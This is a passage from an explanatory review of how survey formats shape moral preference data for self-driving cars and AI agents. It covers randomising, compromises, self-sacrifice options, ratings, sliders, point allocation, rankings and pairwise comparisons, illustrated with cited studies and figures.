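Support for ignoring age fell by 36 percentage points from the first row to the last, while support for ignoring sex fell by eight. Paulo and colleagues suggest that framing could explain the difference for age, since Bigman and Gray asked about equality directly without defining it, whereas the survey by Paulo and colleagues asked about it only through particular rules.

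Wording may not account for all 36 points. The surveys took place up to four and a half years apart, and the respondents came from different panels. The last survey had only 102 respondents, so sampling error alone could move its figure by about ten points in either direction, though that is only half the gap between the second and third rows. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to randomly assign respondents from one sample to the three versions.

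The contrast with sex is still informative, because most people apparently object firmly to cars that take sex into account, whether the alternative is vague or specific. With age, many people seem drawn both to equal treatment and to saving children. An answer about treating everyone's lives equally appeals to the first feeling, while one that specifies a coin toss between a child and a pensioner makes the second harder to ignore. In the survey by Paulo and colleagues, everyone who rejected the impartial answers on age saved the child. Users of the Moral Machine's optional sliders could also have weighted the young and the elderly equally, but most still favoured the young.

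The respondents behind the lowest figure knew most about what the car would do, but their only impartial answer might have been a rule they disliked, so that figure may not be the closest to a considered preference. The 77.3% probably overstates support for a car that ignores age, and the 41.2% may understate it. A policymaker who reads only one of these surveys could conclude either that most people want cars to ignore age or that most people don't, depending on the survey.

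### Leaving the outcome to chance

In their 2024 chapter, Paulo and colleagues suspected that people who ask for equality might not want it if a survey told them it meant randomising. A coin toss between a larger and a smaller group would kill the larger one half the time. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) had already tested such a case, with the odds stated, in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*.

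Their first study took place in a laboratory at a German university. Students earned an average of €8.70 by doing a tedious task. The researchers then put them into groups of four and made one member of each group the decider. The decider could wipe out the earnings of one group member, wipe out those of the other two, or let a computer pick between these outcomes with equal probability. The decider knew nothing about the three people, and so had no apparent reason to take money from two of them instead of one. If the computer picked, an average of 1.5 people would lose their pay.

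In the hypothetical condition, where everyone kept their money, 34.6% of the 52 deciders let the computer choose and 55.8% took the money from one person. In the condition with real losses, 46% of the 50 deciders let the computer choose and 48% took the money from one person.

The samples are too small to support Bodenschatz and colleagues' conclusion that randomising is more attractive when the dilemma is real. The two percentages represent 18 and 23 people, and their 95% confidence intervals, 22% to 49% and 32% to 61%, overlap across most of their range. The study does give some reason to think that some people still want to randomise when somebody will actually lose out, though losing an hour's wages is much less serious than dying in a crash.

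Their third study used larger samples of Americans and asked about machines. In one scenario, which 389 people answered, an empty self-driving car had to kill one pedestrian, kill two, or choose between these outcomes at random. Most people (67.6%) wanted it to kill one, but a substantial minority (30.6%) wanted it to randomise, even though that might kill an additional person. That minority is larger than the 17.9% who chose equality on the question about number in Bigman and Gray's second study, which suggests that a clearly specified lottery is not necessarily less popular than a vague promise of equality.

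The other scenario involved a hospital algorithm during the Covid-19 pandemic. Two patients needed a breathing tube, but only one specialist was available. One patient was 50, with a 75% chance of survival, and the other was 59, with an 85% chance. Of the 372 respondents, 51.1% wanted the algorithm to choose at random. Another 32% would have let the younger patient die, and 16.9% would have let the older one die.

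Bodenschatz and colleagues had expected more people to randomise here, because it is less clear which choice does the most good. The younger patient might gain more years of life, but the older patient has better odds. The two scenarios also differ in several other ways, including that the hospital case describes the patients individually and drew on a crisis that respondents were living through. It is hard to tell which of these differences raised the figure from 30.6% to 51.1%.

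### A view or a way out

People might choose a third answer because they believe that a car should ignore sex or that a lottery is fair. They might also choose it to avoid the unpleasant task of picking a victim. If the second explanation is right, offering a third answer makes a survey less informative, because people who could have reached a judgement no longer have to try.

The laboratory experiment rules out one version of this explanation. Deciders could not use the computer to avoid finding out who had lost the money, because they knew from the instructions that they would be told. They could still have used it to avoid feeling responsible. Bodenschatz and colleagues think this unlikely, since half of a separate group of students rated randomising as the most moral of the three decisions. Those ratings show that some people sincerely defend randomising, but not that the deciders did,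 because the raters were different people and had no decision of their own to avoid.

Looking at where third answers are popular also doesn't help much to explain why people choose them. People choose equal treatment far more often for sex than for number, as one would expect if they have views about which features should count. But people looking for a way out would do the same, because choosing between a man and a woman is harder than choosing between one death and three. The hospital case fits both explanations for a similar reason. Bodenschatz and colleagues note that respondents may have found it harder to compare two patients' ages and chances of survival than to compare one death with two.

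Better evidence comes from questions that ask people to react to what a car does, without having to make a painful choice themselves. In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), De Freitas and Cikara studied reactions to cars that kill members of particular groups. According to Paulo and colleagues, people were morally outraged when a car was programmed to kill a particular group deliberately, such as the elderly or the young, even if it was not a group they favoured. They were less outraged when the car killed at random. Since they had no choice to make, a wish to avoid choosing can't easily explain why they objected more to one car than the other.

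De Freitas and Cikara took their results as a sign that people prefer randomness. Paulo and colleagues argue instead that people like random choices because they are impartial. Their own survey partly supports this reading, since inaction was more popular than chance. To test it directly in a study that measures outrage, researchers would need to include a car that kills neither deliberately nor at random, such as one that always stays on course.

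Bigman and Gray also found a preference for impartial cars without offering a third answer. In their third study, people had to choose which of two cars to allow on the road, and 89.9% chose one that ignores personal features over one that takes them into account. Nobody could use the impartial car to avoid choosing, since picking it was one of the two choices. However, the other car used age, sex and status together, so someone who wanted cars to favour children but strongly opposed favouring the rich would probably have rejected it too. The result supports the view that most people sincerely object to cars that sort victims by personal features in general, but it doesn't show whether they would object to a car that considered only age.

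## Adding compromises and new courses of action

Whether a car decides who dies by inaction, a coin toss or alternation, somebody still dies. In situations other than crashes, a machine can often do something that a forced choice leaves out.

Suppose an AI agent answers messages for a clinic. A sixteen-year-old patient writes that she has stopped taking her epilepsy medicine and asks the agent not to tell her parents. A forced choice would offer two options, telling her parents or keeping the secret. As a compromise, the agent could keep the secret for one day, urge her to restart, and tell her parents only if she hasn't. A reframed action would change the problem, for example by having the agent ask a nurse to phone her and find out why she stopped. If the medicine was making her ill, switching to a different one might remove the need for secrecy.

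In the notation for decision rules, compromises and reframed actions both belong to *Y*(*x*), the set of outputs available in the situation, but the forced choice left them out. Choi, Yang and colleagues define the two types in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* A compromise must preserve at least one moral aim from each original option and contain a concrete decision rule, such as the one-day limit. A reframed action must bring in a new moral principle, someone left out of the original options, or a different time scale or institution. Both types must ease the conflict but need not remove it.

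### Sparing some of the civilians

Most sacrificial dilemmas don't allow a compromise. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) introduces one that does. Country A is certain to win a war against country B, whose rulers started it against their people's will. The soldiers on both sides are conscripts. Country A can fight on conventionally, which kills soldiers, or bomb civilians, which brings an earlier surrender and saves soldiers. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs, and almost none will die if it kills 4 million civilians. Country A can also kill any number of civilians in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

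The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Each person answered 21 versions with different numbers, and answered them all again in a scenario where either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Six of the versions offered only the two extremes, and the other 15 also offered intermediate options.

Seventy-one percent of participants chose an intermediate option at least once, though everyone had 30 opportunities to do so. Those who compromised chose an intermediate option 58% of the time when there was one. But random clicking could produce a similar figure, since some versions had seven options, five of them intermediate, and a random click in those versions would select a compromise 71% of the time. To tell whether the compromises are meaningful, one has to check whether each person's answers are consistent with one another.

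### Coherent answers or a retreat to the middle

Guzmán and colleagues used a standard from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. It forbids choices that imply both that one outcome is better than another and that the other is at least as good. Two of their versions show how a person can break it:

| Soldiers at risk | Options, as (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions |
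|---|---|
| 6 million | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) |
| 7 million | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |

Suppose 6 million soldiers are at risk and someone picks (0, 6), which saves no civilians and 6 million soldiers, over (1, 4). She lets a million civilians die to save 2 million more soldiers. Since (1, 4) is better than (1, 3), her choice implies that (0, 6) is better than (1, 3). When 7 million soldiers are at risk, she picks (1, 3) over (0, 7), refusing to let a million civilians die to save 4 million more soldiers. Since (0, 7) is better than (0, 6), this choice implies that (1, 3) is better than (0, 6), which contradicts what her first choice implied.

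Contradictions can also run through chains of three or more answers, and a set of 21 answers can contain up to 152 contradictions. Simulated respondents who clicked at random had a median of 61. For a second simulated group, the researchers drew each of the 21 answers separately from the participants' real answers. This group reacted to the numbers as people did on average, but still had a median of 45. Among the real people who compromised, the median was zero when neither group had consented to the war, and 59% had no contradictions.

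The test rules out random clicking. But someone who always spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers will pass it, apart from rounding, because those choices maximise the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. This rule is a counterexample to Guzmán and colleagues' claim that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that pass their test.

The better evidence against such a habit is that the answers moved with the facts. The researchers fitted a function to the average answers, where *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* is the number of soldiers saved, and a higher *v* means that the outcome feels more right. With their estimates, it is close to

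*v* = √(α*c*) + √((1 − α)*s*)

The weight on civilians, α, was 0.61 when neither group had consented, 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. With α at 0.61, the function implies saving about 56% of the soldiers if each civilian death saves two soldiers, and about 82% if it saves seven. A person who always splits the difference would save 50% in both cases.

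Averages could hide a group who stuck to the middle while other people switched between extremes. But 78% of all participants changed at least some answers when one group's consent changed, so at least two-thirds of those who compromised must have been among them.

The psychologist Joshua Greene had proposed that the thought of killing innocent people triggers an emotional alarm that people cannot weigh against other values. Guzmán and colleagues took the compromises as evidence against this proposal. According to *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), Greene responded that his theory allows compromises, but did not dispute that people made them coherently. For survey design, this disagreement about mental processes matters less than the finding that many people held a consistent position between the extremes. The six two-option versions could only record that position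 as one extreme or the other.

Participants were told to say what they felt was right, even if they thought something else. Their answers are therefore evidence of coherent intuitions, and some people might revise them on reflection.

### Extra options for AI advisers and agents

Choi and colleagues added a compromise and a reframed action to each of 307 dilemmas. In 156 of them, adapted from film plots, a person faces a moral conflict that an AI might advise on. In the other 151, an AI agent has to act in settings such as healthcare, education and business. Trained writers with graduate-level education wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered the results.

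One group saw only the original two options, and a separate group saw all four. Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers took the majority's choice. The percentages below appear to be shares of dilemmas rather than of individual answers.

| People's choice among four options | Added options written by people | Added options written by GPT-5 | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
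| Compromise | 34.8% | 37.8% | 25% |
| Reframed action | 25.6% | 24.5% | 25% |
| Either added option | 60.4% | 62.2% | 50% |

Two of the four options were new, so people choosing at random would have picked a new one half the time. The actual figures are only 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and compromises account for almost all of the difference. Reframed actions were chosen no more often than chance would predict, though slightly more often than the average original option, which was chosen in about 19% to 20% of dilemmas.

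Only 31 people took part across the two experiments. All were between 19 and 34, and 24 were women. The number of dilemmas makes the results look more reliable than they are, because the same few people judged many of them. Different people saw the two versions, so nobody can tell how many would have changed their answer if given the other version.

To see which values the choices served, the researchers had a language model label each option with up to three of 16 values. In the dilemmas for AI agents, the extra options raised freedom's share of the values behind people's choices by 4.5 percentage points, cooperation's by 4.1 and adaptability's by 2.7. Protection and justice each lost 3.9 points, and care lost 2.9. In the dilemmas for advisers, wisdom gained the most (5.8 points), while justice and truthfulness lost the most.

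These shifts don't show that people came to care less about protection. A compromise almost has to involve cooperation or adaptability, so those labels become more common when people choose one. Somebody who has the nurse phone the girl may care about her safety as much as somebody who tells her parents. The same caution applies to the two-option results, because a value can only score well if the survey offers an option that serves it.

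The question's wording may matter too. Choi and colleagues asked language models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. When they replaced these criteria with neutral wording, all 12 models they tested chose the added options less often. They did not repeat this test with people.

An added option can reverse the order of the original two without changing anyone's preference between them. Suppose 60 people would tell the girl's parents and 40 would keep her secret. If 30 of the 60 switch to the compromise and nobody else does, keeping the secret leads telling the parents 40 to 30. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model to several options would not allow this reversal, because it keeps the ratio between the original two at 60 to 40. But Shallow et al. (2011) observed a similar effect in trolley problems, where saving the greater number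 could become less appealing when people chose from a combined set of options.

### Offering to die instead

In 2008, Thomson added a third option to the trolley problem. Her bystander can do nothing and let five people die, turn the trolley onto one workman, or turn it onto himself. She argued that a bystander who would not sacrifice his own life is not entitled to sacrifice someone else's. She concluded that he may not turn the trolley onto the workman even when self-sacrifice is impossible, which reversed her earlier view.

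Di Nucci (2013), in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem*, describes how Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser put these three options to the public. When the question was about "you", 48% would kill the workman, 33.7% would kill themselves and 18.2% would do nothing. Huebner and Hauser thought this counted against Thomson, since so few people let the trolley run on. Di Nucci replied that Thomson's argument was about what people should think of the original two-option case after considering self-sacrifice. He therefore asked 152 people about the original case and varied which question they saw first.

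Among the 45 people who saw the original case first, 66.7% would turn the trolley onto the workman. Among the 75 who first answered a version that offered self-sacrifice as an option, 38.7% would do so in the original case. Another 32 people first saw a version with three options but no self-sacrifice, and 56.3% of them would turn the trolley in the original case. The study shows that an earlier question can change people's answers to a forced choice. It does not establish that the self-sacrifice option caused the change, because the third group was small and its result did not differ significantly from either of the others.

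Some people suggest self-sacrifice without being prompted. The footbridge case usually specifies that only the heavy man can stop the trolley. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) reports that several of Huebner and Hauser's participants offered to jump anyway, including one who gave their weight as 220. Unlike a forced choice, an open interview can record such proposals.

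Sachdeva and colleagues asked 122 students in India and the United States to rate how much they approved of each sacrifice, from 1 to 6. In the footbridge dilemma, the average rating was 3.78 for jumping off the bridge themselves and 3.31 for pushing somebody else. When a switch would redirect the trolley, ratings did not differ significantly between sacrificing themselves and sacrificing somebody else. The usual footbridge dilemma therefore leaves out an option, jumping, that these respondents rated higher than pushing.

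Thomson's argument is harder to apply to a self-driving car, which has no life to sacrifice. The closest equivalent is a passenger, and Bonnefon and colleagues found that people admired cars that sacrifice their passengers but were less keen to buy one. A respondent who would program cars to sacrifice pedestrians, but would never accept the same risk as a passenger, is open to Thomson's objection. A survey could identify such respondents by asking about both situations.

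### When to force the choice

Some situations offer no third option, such as when a car's brakes have failed and there is one second left to act. Choi and colleagues told their writers to skip any dilemma they found truly intractable, so the 60.4% covers only dilemmas for which someone had thought of another course of action. In the adviser dilemmas about safety and security, people rarely chose either added option.

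A compromise can also favor one side without appearing to. If the girl is likely to have a seizure within hours, keeping her secret for a day is nearly the same as keeping it outright. When two evaluators scored compromises on whether they gave both sides real weight, those written by people averaged only 57.3 out of 100, while GPT-5's averaged 79.8. The war dilemma largely avoids this problem because every option states how many people of each kind will die.

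A reframed action may only postpone the decision. If the girl doesn't answer the phone, the agent still has to either tell her parents or keep quiet, and a respondent who chose the phone call hasn't said which they prefer. Choi and colleagues also judged the added options only as text, so a popular option might fail in practice.

Researchers who study intuitions may have a different reason to force a choice. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* used rapid choices between two options to limit how far people could adjust their answers to fit their general beliefs. This is a sensible way to find out which value comes to mind more strongly, but it is poorly suited to working out what an agent with time to deliberate should do.

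The format should therefore match what the machine can do. A survey should offer two options when the machine must take one of only two actions, and add intermediate options when it can divide or limit the harm, provided each option states the amounts. Reframed actions belong in a survey about an agent that has the time and authority to carry them out, followed by a forced choice in case they fail. Di Nucci's results suggest that the earlier question may influence the forced choice, so a separate group should answer the forced choice alone.

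## Ratings, sliders, points and rankings

Even when the list includes compromises, a choice shows only which option a person likes best. Suppose two people both want the clinic's AI agent to keep the girl's secret. One thinks this is plainly right and the other thinks it is only slightly less bad than telling her parents, but they give the same answer. To tell them apart, researchers can ask them to rate each option, move a slider, divide points among the options or rank the whole list.

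### Ratings

To rate an action, a person picks a number on a fixed scale, for example from 1 ("completely unacceptable") to 7 ("completely acceptable"). Unlike a forced choice, ratings let people accept or reject both options.

People may not mean the same thing by the same number. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, tried to give each rating the same meaning for everyone by labeling it. Participants gave one to five stars to a driver who had hit one group of pedestrians to spare another. Two stars meant that they were inclined to disagree with the driver but thought the pictures might leave out something relevant. That label combines mild disapproval with doubt about the facts, so a person who mildly disapproves and has no such doubt has no accurate rating to choose.

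A midpoint is ambiguous too, because people may pick it when they are torn, indifferent or bored. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024) used a six-point scale, which has no midpoint and so pushed participants to take a stance. This brings back part of the forced choice, though someone who is torn can still answer 3 or 4 to show that she leans only slightly.

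Caro-Burnett and Kaneko treated some middling ratings as a sign of carelessness. In three control questions, the driver hit three pedestrians to spare one or two of the same age group. They flagged anyone who gave this driver three stars or more, or who answered very quickly, and only 63% of the 529 participants in their first experiment passed. In pilot interviews, some people who had failed admitted that they had misunderstood the task or answered untruthfully. But three stars can also be a sincere answer from someone who thinks the choice of who dies shouldn't depend on numbers, like the people in the survey by Bodenschatz and colleagues who wanted the car to randomise.

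Even experts can use the same scale differently. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's answers on several factors. On how well the chatbot set boundaries, one expert gave 332 of 360 answers a 2, while another spread their scores over 3, 4 and 5. In about 85% of random pairs (0.92 × 0.92), the first expert gave both answers a 2, so these ratings rarely show which of two answers that expert thought was better.

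A common remedy is to rescale each person's scores so that everyone has the same average and spread. This works if the experts share a standard but use different numbers to express it. According to the study, however, they had different standards for what counts as adequate. If the strict expert really thinks almost every answer is poor, rescaling removes that opinion.

Asking for more ratings doesn't guarantee more information. One expert's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that both reflected a single overall impression.

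### What the rating question asks

Small changes in wording can make judgements harsher. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes an experiment by O'Hara and colleagues in which people judged moral transgressions more severely when the question contained "wrong" or "inappropriate" than when it contained "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The choice of word also matters in questions about machines because somebody may think it wrong for a car to swerve into a man without thinking that a car can be blameworthy.

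A bigger change is to ask what respondents would do themselves. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas, most of them about sacrificing somebody for the sake of more people. Each dilemma was followed by two yes-or-no questions, "Is it acceptable to…?" and then "Would you…?" Students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time but said they would carry it out 51% of the time. When the victim was a stranger, the figures were 50% and 58% respectively. The difference reversed when the victim was a parent, child or sibling, with 38% calling the sacrifice acceptable and 30% saying they would carry it out.

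Carron and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction. Their 334 psychology students rated, from 1 to 6, how appropriate three sacrifices were and how willing they would be to carry them out. Appropriateness averaged 2.61 and willingness 2.29. Each sacrifice involved killing someone with one's own hands, for instance by pushing a stranger off a footbridge, which may explain why people were more reluctant to act than to approve.

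Only 71 of the 334 students (21%) had the same average on both questions. Another 197 were less willing to act than to approve, and 66 were more willing. Some of these differences may be noise, because a change of one point on one dilemma would make a student's two averages differ.

Better evidence that the two questions measure different things comes from influences that affect answers to only one of them. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* likewise found that people were more willing to make a sacrifice when it seemed likely to work, but did not judge the sacrifice differently.

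Respondents don't steer a self-driving car, so the closest questions to "Would you…?" are whether they would design or buy one that behaves in a given way. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) asked 460 people in China both questions and also had them rate how acceptable each design was. In the scenario, a car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians and can swerve, but swerving will kill either its owner or one other pedestrian.

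| What the car is programmed to do | Would design it | Would buy it | Average acceptability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect its owner, but minimise deaths if only pedestrians are at risk | 83.9% | 77.4% | 5.0 |
| Minimise the highest risk of death that anyone faces | 58.3% | 55.7% | 4.3 |
| Minimise deaths, even if its owner dies | 55.7% | 44.1% | 4.0 |
| Protect its owner, whatever happens to pedestrians | 39.1% | 41.5% | 3.5 |

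The designs ranked in the same order in every column, so the format did not affect their ranking, but it did affect how popular a design appeared. A majority would design a car that minimises deaths, but only a minority would buy one. The mixed design's large lead in the top row may also be partly due to the survey's fixed order, which put it last, straight after the car that always protects its owner.

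People may also be unsure whether a question is about their own opinion or society's. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's participants rated individual crashes about the same whether a human or an AI was driving. But when asked how far they agreed that it is "acceptable" for drivers to make ethical decisions, they gave autonomous cars 0.66 stars fewer than experienced human drivers. Each person saw one of three versions of this statement. The gap was 0.80 stars in the plain version and about the same in the version about what society thinks. It was 0.38 stars when the statement began "Regardless of what society may think, according to your personal opinion".

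The researchers concluded that people had read the plain statement as a question about what society accepts. That is plausible, although telling people to disregard society may also encourage less conventional answers. Either way, a low rating for "acceptable" may partly reflect what respondents think other people would accept.

### The Moral Machine's sliders

After finishing their 13 dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could agree to help the researchers understand their decisions. Those who agreed saw nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other. Visitors could drag the handle towards the group they wanted to save, or leave it in the middle to treat both equally. Awad and colleagues published the results from 585,531 users, about a quarter of all participants, in their 2020 reply to Bigman and Gray.

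The sliders broadly agreed with the dilemmas on eight of the nine features. Most users still favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the elderly, and people crossing legally. The dilemmas had shown only weak preferences on sex, fitness, staying on course, and pedestrians versus passengers, and for these features the most common slider position was the middle.

Social status was the exception. In the dilemmas, users had tended to save people of higher status, with an AMCE of 0.35, but on the sliders their most common answer was to treat everyone equally. This gap led Awad and colleagues to suspect a hidden bias in the dilemma answers.

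The agreement on the other eight features is weaker evidence than it seems, because the website started each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices that user had just made. People often stay close to a number they are given, an effect known as anchoring. A user who had saved the young in both dilemmas about age would probably have found the handle near the baby, and could confirm that preference without moving it.

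Awad and colleagues point out that more than 99% of the people who saw the page moved at least one slider. But the number who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496. The most-moved slider can therefore account for nearly all of the 99%, and about two-thirds of users left the least-moved slider where the website had put it.

To deal with this, the researchers also analyzed each slider using only responses from people who had moved it, and found the same pattern. This analysis still includes people who moved the handle only slightly from its starting point, and it excludes anyone who left the slider alone because they agreed with the estimate.

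The result for social status is more convincing because many users moved that slider away from its starting position, even though anchoring should have pulled their answers towards the choices they had already made. A wish to look respectable could still explain part of the gap, since a slider labelled as a social status preference makes the issue much more obvious than a picture of a crash does.

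The users had also volunteered for an extra task, so they were probably more interested in the subject than other visitors, and perhaps more inclined to reconsider their answers. Researchers could avoid the anchoring problem by hiding the handle until the user clicks on the line, or by starting it at a random point. They would still have to find out what users mean by the middle position, which had no description on these sliders. It could mean that age should never count, or that the user had no opinion.

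Sliders also don't make people set priorities. Someone can set all nine to the maximum, which shows that every feature matters to her but not what the car should do when those features conflict.

### Dividing 100 points

People have to set priorities when they divide a fixed number of points, because each point they give one option leaves one fewer for the others. Bodenschatz and colleagues used this format to find out whether people regard randomising as moral or just as a way to avoid a decision. They told 72 students about three decision-makers from their laboratory experiment. One had taken the earnings of one person, another had taken the earnings of two, and the third had let a computer pick between these outcomes. The students divided 100 points among the three, giving more to decisions they considered more moral.

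On average, students gave 45.1 points to the decider who randomised, 43.6 to the one who took money from a single person, and the remaining 11 or so to the one who took money from two people. Thirty-six students gave the most points to randomising, 33 gave the most to taking from one person, and three had no single favourite.

Although the averages were this close, the spread shows that the students did not all think the two decisions equally good. The standard deviation for randomising was 28 points, as large as if half of the students had given it 73 points and the other half 17. A forced choice would have revealed the nearly even split, but not that so many students were far from indifferent.

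Bonnefon and colleagues had 267 people divide 100 points among car algorithms three times, according to how moral the algorithms were, how comfortable participants were with other people's cars using them, and how likely participants were to buy a car that used them. An algorithm that kills the car's own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for buying. An algorithm that saved the ten by swerving into a pedestrian received significantly more points for buying, so the reluctance was specifically about dying as a passenger rather than about sacrificing one person for ten.

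Points don't show whether people want any of these cars, since someone who would never buy one still has to allocate all 100 points. The purchase ratings in an earlier survey by the same researchers measured this, and even the car that protects its passengers reached only the middle of the scale.

The points an option gets also depend on the other options listed. Suppose a respondent thinks that randomising and minimising deaths are equally moral, and gives each 50 points. If the researcher replaces "randomise" with two versions, a coin toss and a lottery, the respondent may give them 25 each. Minimising deaths would then look like the favourite, although the respondent's opinion hasn't changed.

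### Rankings

A ranking shows what people want if they can't have their first choice. Suppose someone ranks four instructions for the car in this order: stay on course, pick at random, always spare the woman, always spare the man. She wants the car to ignore sex, but would rather it favoured women than men. Her ranking records both attitudes, whereas Bigman and Gray needed two groups of people to find that both are common, and still couldn't see them together in one person's answers.

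A ranking of four instructions doesn't record how much better a respondent thinks one is than the next. She may find the top two almost equally good and the bottom two monstrous, or be nearly indifferent among all four. Researchers could recover some of this information by asking her to draw a line below the last instruction she would accept. They could also allow ties, since a strict ranking forces people to invent differences where they see none.

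Long lists are hard to rank because the number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly. Ranking four instructions settles six comparisons, while ranking ten settles 45. People who tire are likely to rank their most and least favourite instructions with some care and the middle ones carelessly, but the result will look just as orderly as a careful ranking. If the middle is mostly noise, asking only for the best three and the worst three would lose less information than it seems to.

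### Why formats can reverse an order

Graded formats have mostly added detail to what a choice shows, but they can also contradict it. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over one with a poor chance of a large win, yet put a higher price on the second bet. They called this a preference reversal.

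*Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment by Slovic. One baseball player had a batting average of .273 and 26 home runs. Another had a better average, .287, and participants filled in how many home runs would make him equally valuable, a task known as matching. When the same people later chose between the two players they had made equal, they tended to pick the one with the better batting average.

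In 1988, Slovic, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath explained such results by the prominence effect, in which people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they match. When choosing, people tend to look for a reason, and "he is the better hitter" is an easy one to give. When matching, they have to set an exact exchange rate between the attributes, which makes them consider both carefully.

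Erlandsson and colleagues tested this with medical projects that could save only some patients. For example, people stated how many men one project must save to be as attractive as another that saves 100 women. Between 88% and 95% treated men and women as equally valuable. When they later had to choose between projects they had matched, over 80% helped the women. They also tended to choose children over adults, even when the numbers they had matched meant that the children's project saved fewer patients.

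This closely resembles Bigman and Gray's finding for sex, which came from two separate groups of people. Erlandsson and colleagues asked the same people both questions, so differences between groups can't explain the contrast.

For sex, however, the choice may have been only a tie-breaker. Someone who values men and women equally has to pick one project when each saves 100 people, and may pick the one that saves women without thinking that women matter more. Offering a choice between saving 100 women and saving 101 men would help to settle this, because a person who uses sex only to break ties would save the men.

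The prominence effect could change whom a car saves when the people at risk differ in age. Suppose a car can save either two children or four adults. A respondent says that saving two children is as good as saving three adults, so one child counts for 1.5 adults, and a car using that weight would save the adults. When she has to choose, she thinks mainly about the children, and one child counts for 2.5 adults, so the car would save the children. These figures are invented, but Erlandsson and colleagues observed a shift in the same direction.

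| | When she matches | When she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One child counts for | 1.5 adults | 2.5 adults |
| Saving two children is worth | 3 adults | 5 adults |
| Saving four adults is worth | 4 adults | 4 adults |
| The car should save | The four adults | The two children |

An engineer who relied on her matching figure would program the car to hit the children, while one who relied on her choice would program it to hit the adults. Neither answer is obviously her considered preference. The matching figure may be too low because the task made her think about children as quantities, and her choice may give too much weight to whatever is easiest to defend.

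How people rank options can also depend on whether they see them side by side (joint evaluation) or see only one (separate evaluation). Erlandsson and colleagues note that people tend to neglect numbers more in separate evaluation, because a number is hard to judge without another to compare it with. Without a comparison, people can't easily tell whether four is a lot when a car saves four adults, but they can still feel that saving two children matters. If a different group rated each rescue, the children's could therefore get the higher average rating, even if most people who saw both cases preferred to save the four adults.

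Anyone writing a rule for cars has to weigh the groups against each other, which calls for joint evaluation. But after a real crash, people will read about one car and the people it killed, so separate ratings may better predict public anger.

The formats don't always conflict. In one survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the same people rated the most moral way to program a car, their median was 85 out of 100, where 100 meant minimising casualties. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* (Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann, 2025), 34 people decided Moral Machine dilemmas and then rated what they believed was an AI's decision in each. They gave much higher ratings when the AI's choice matched their own. Some of this agreement comes from asking the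 same people both questions, since they will be reluctant to call a choice unacceptable just after making it.

### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

Chatbot developers also have to choose a format when they ask people which answers are better, and some use both ratings and comparisons. In *DARC* (2026), five annotators rated each answer from 0 to 10, and annotators also picked the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with the option of a tie. Before they started, they scored shared examples and received feedback so that they would use the scale in similar ways. They were expected to come within about one point of a reference score, or to pick the reference winner. Such training reduces differences in how people use numbers, but it is risky for moral questions, because an annotator who sincerely disagrees with the reference judgment looks the same as one who has misunderstood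 the scale.

Comparisons often produce more agreement than ratings. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) tested this by having experts judge paintings in matched versions of the two formats. The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a slight leaning that everyone shares can look like a firm consensus, as with the forced questions about sex.

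*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) examined pairwise comparisons and absolute scores with language models as the judges. Comparisons amplified subtle and often unimportant differences, such as tone or style, which judges could more easily overlook when giving absolute scores. Comparisons could also be circular, with a judge preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge giving absolute scores sees one answer at a time, and so may miss a small difference that matters. Human judges may behave differently, and neither this study nor the one on paintings shows how often a person's ratings and comparisons of a chatbot's moral advice would conflict.

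The difference between ratings and comparisons matters most when both answers are bad. Suppose the clinic's agent drafts two replies to the girl who has stopped taking her epilepsy medicine. One scolds her, and the other politely promises secrecy and never mentions the risk of a seizure. An annotator might rate both 2 out of 10, but would probably pick the polite one in a comparison. A system trained only on such comparisons would learn to write more replies like it. Also asking the annotator whether the better reply is good enough to send would catch the problem.

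## What the scenario describes: certainty, risk and realism

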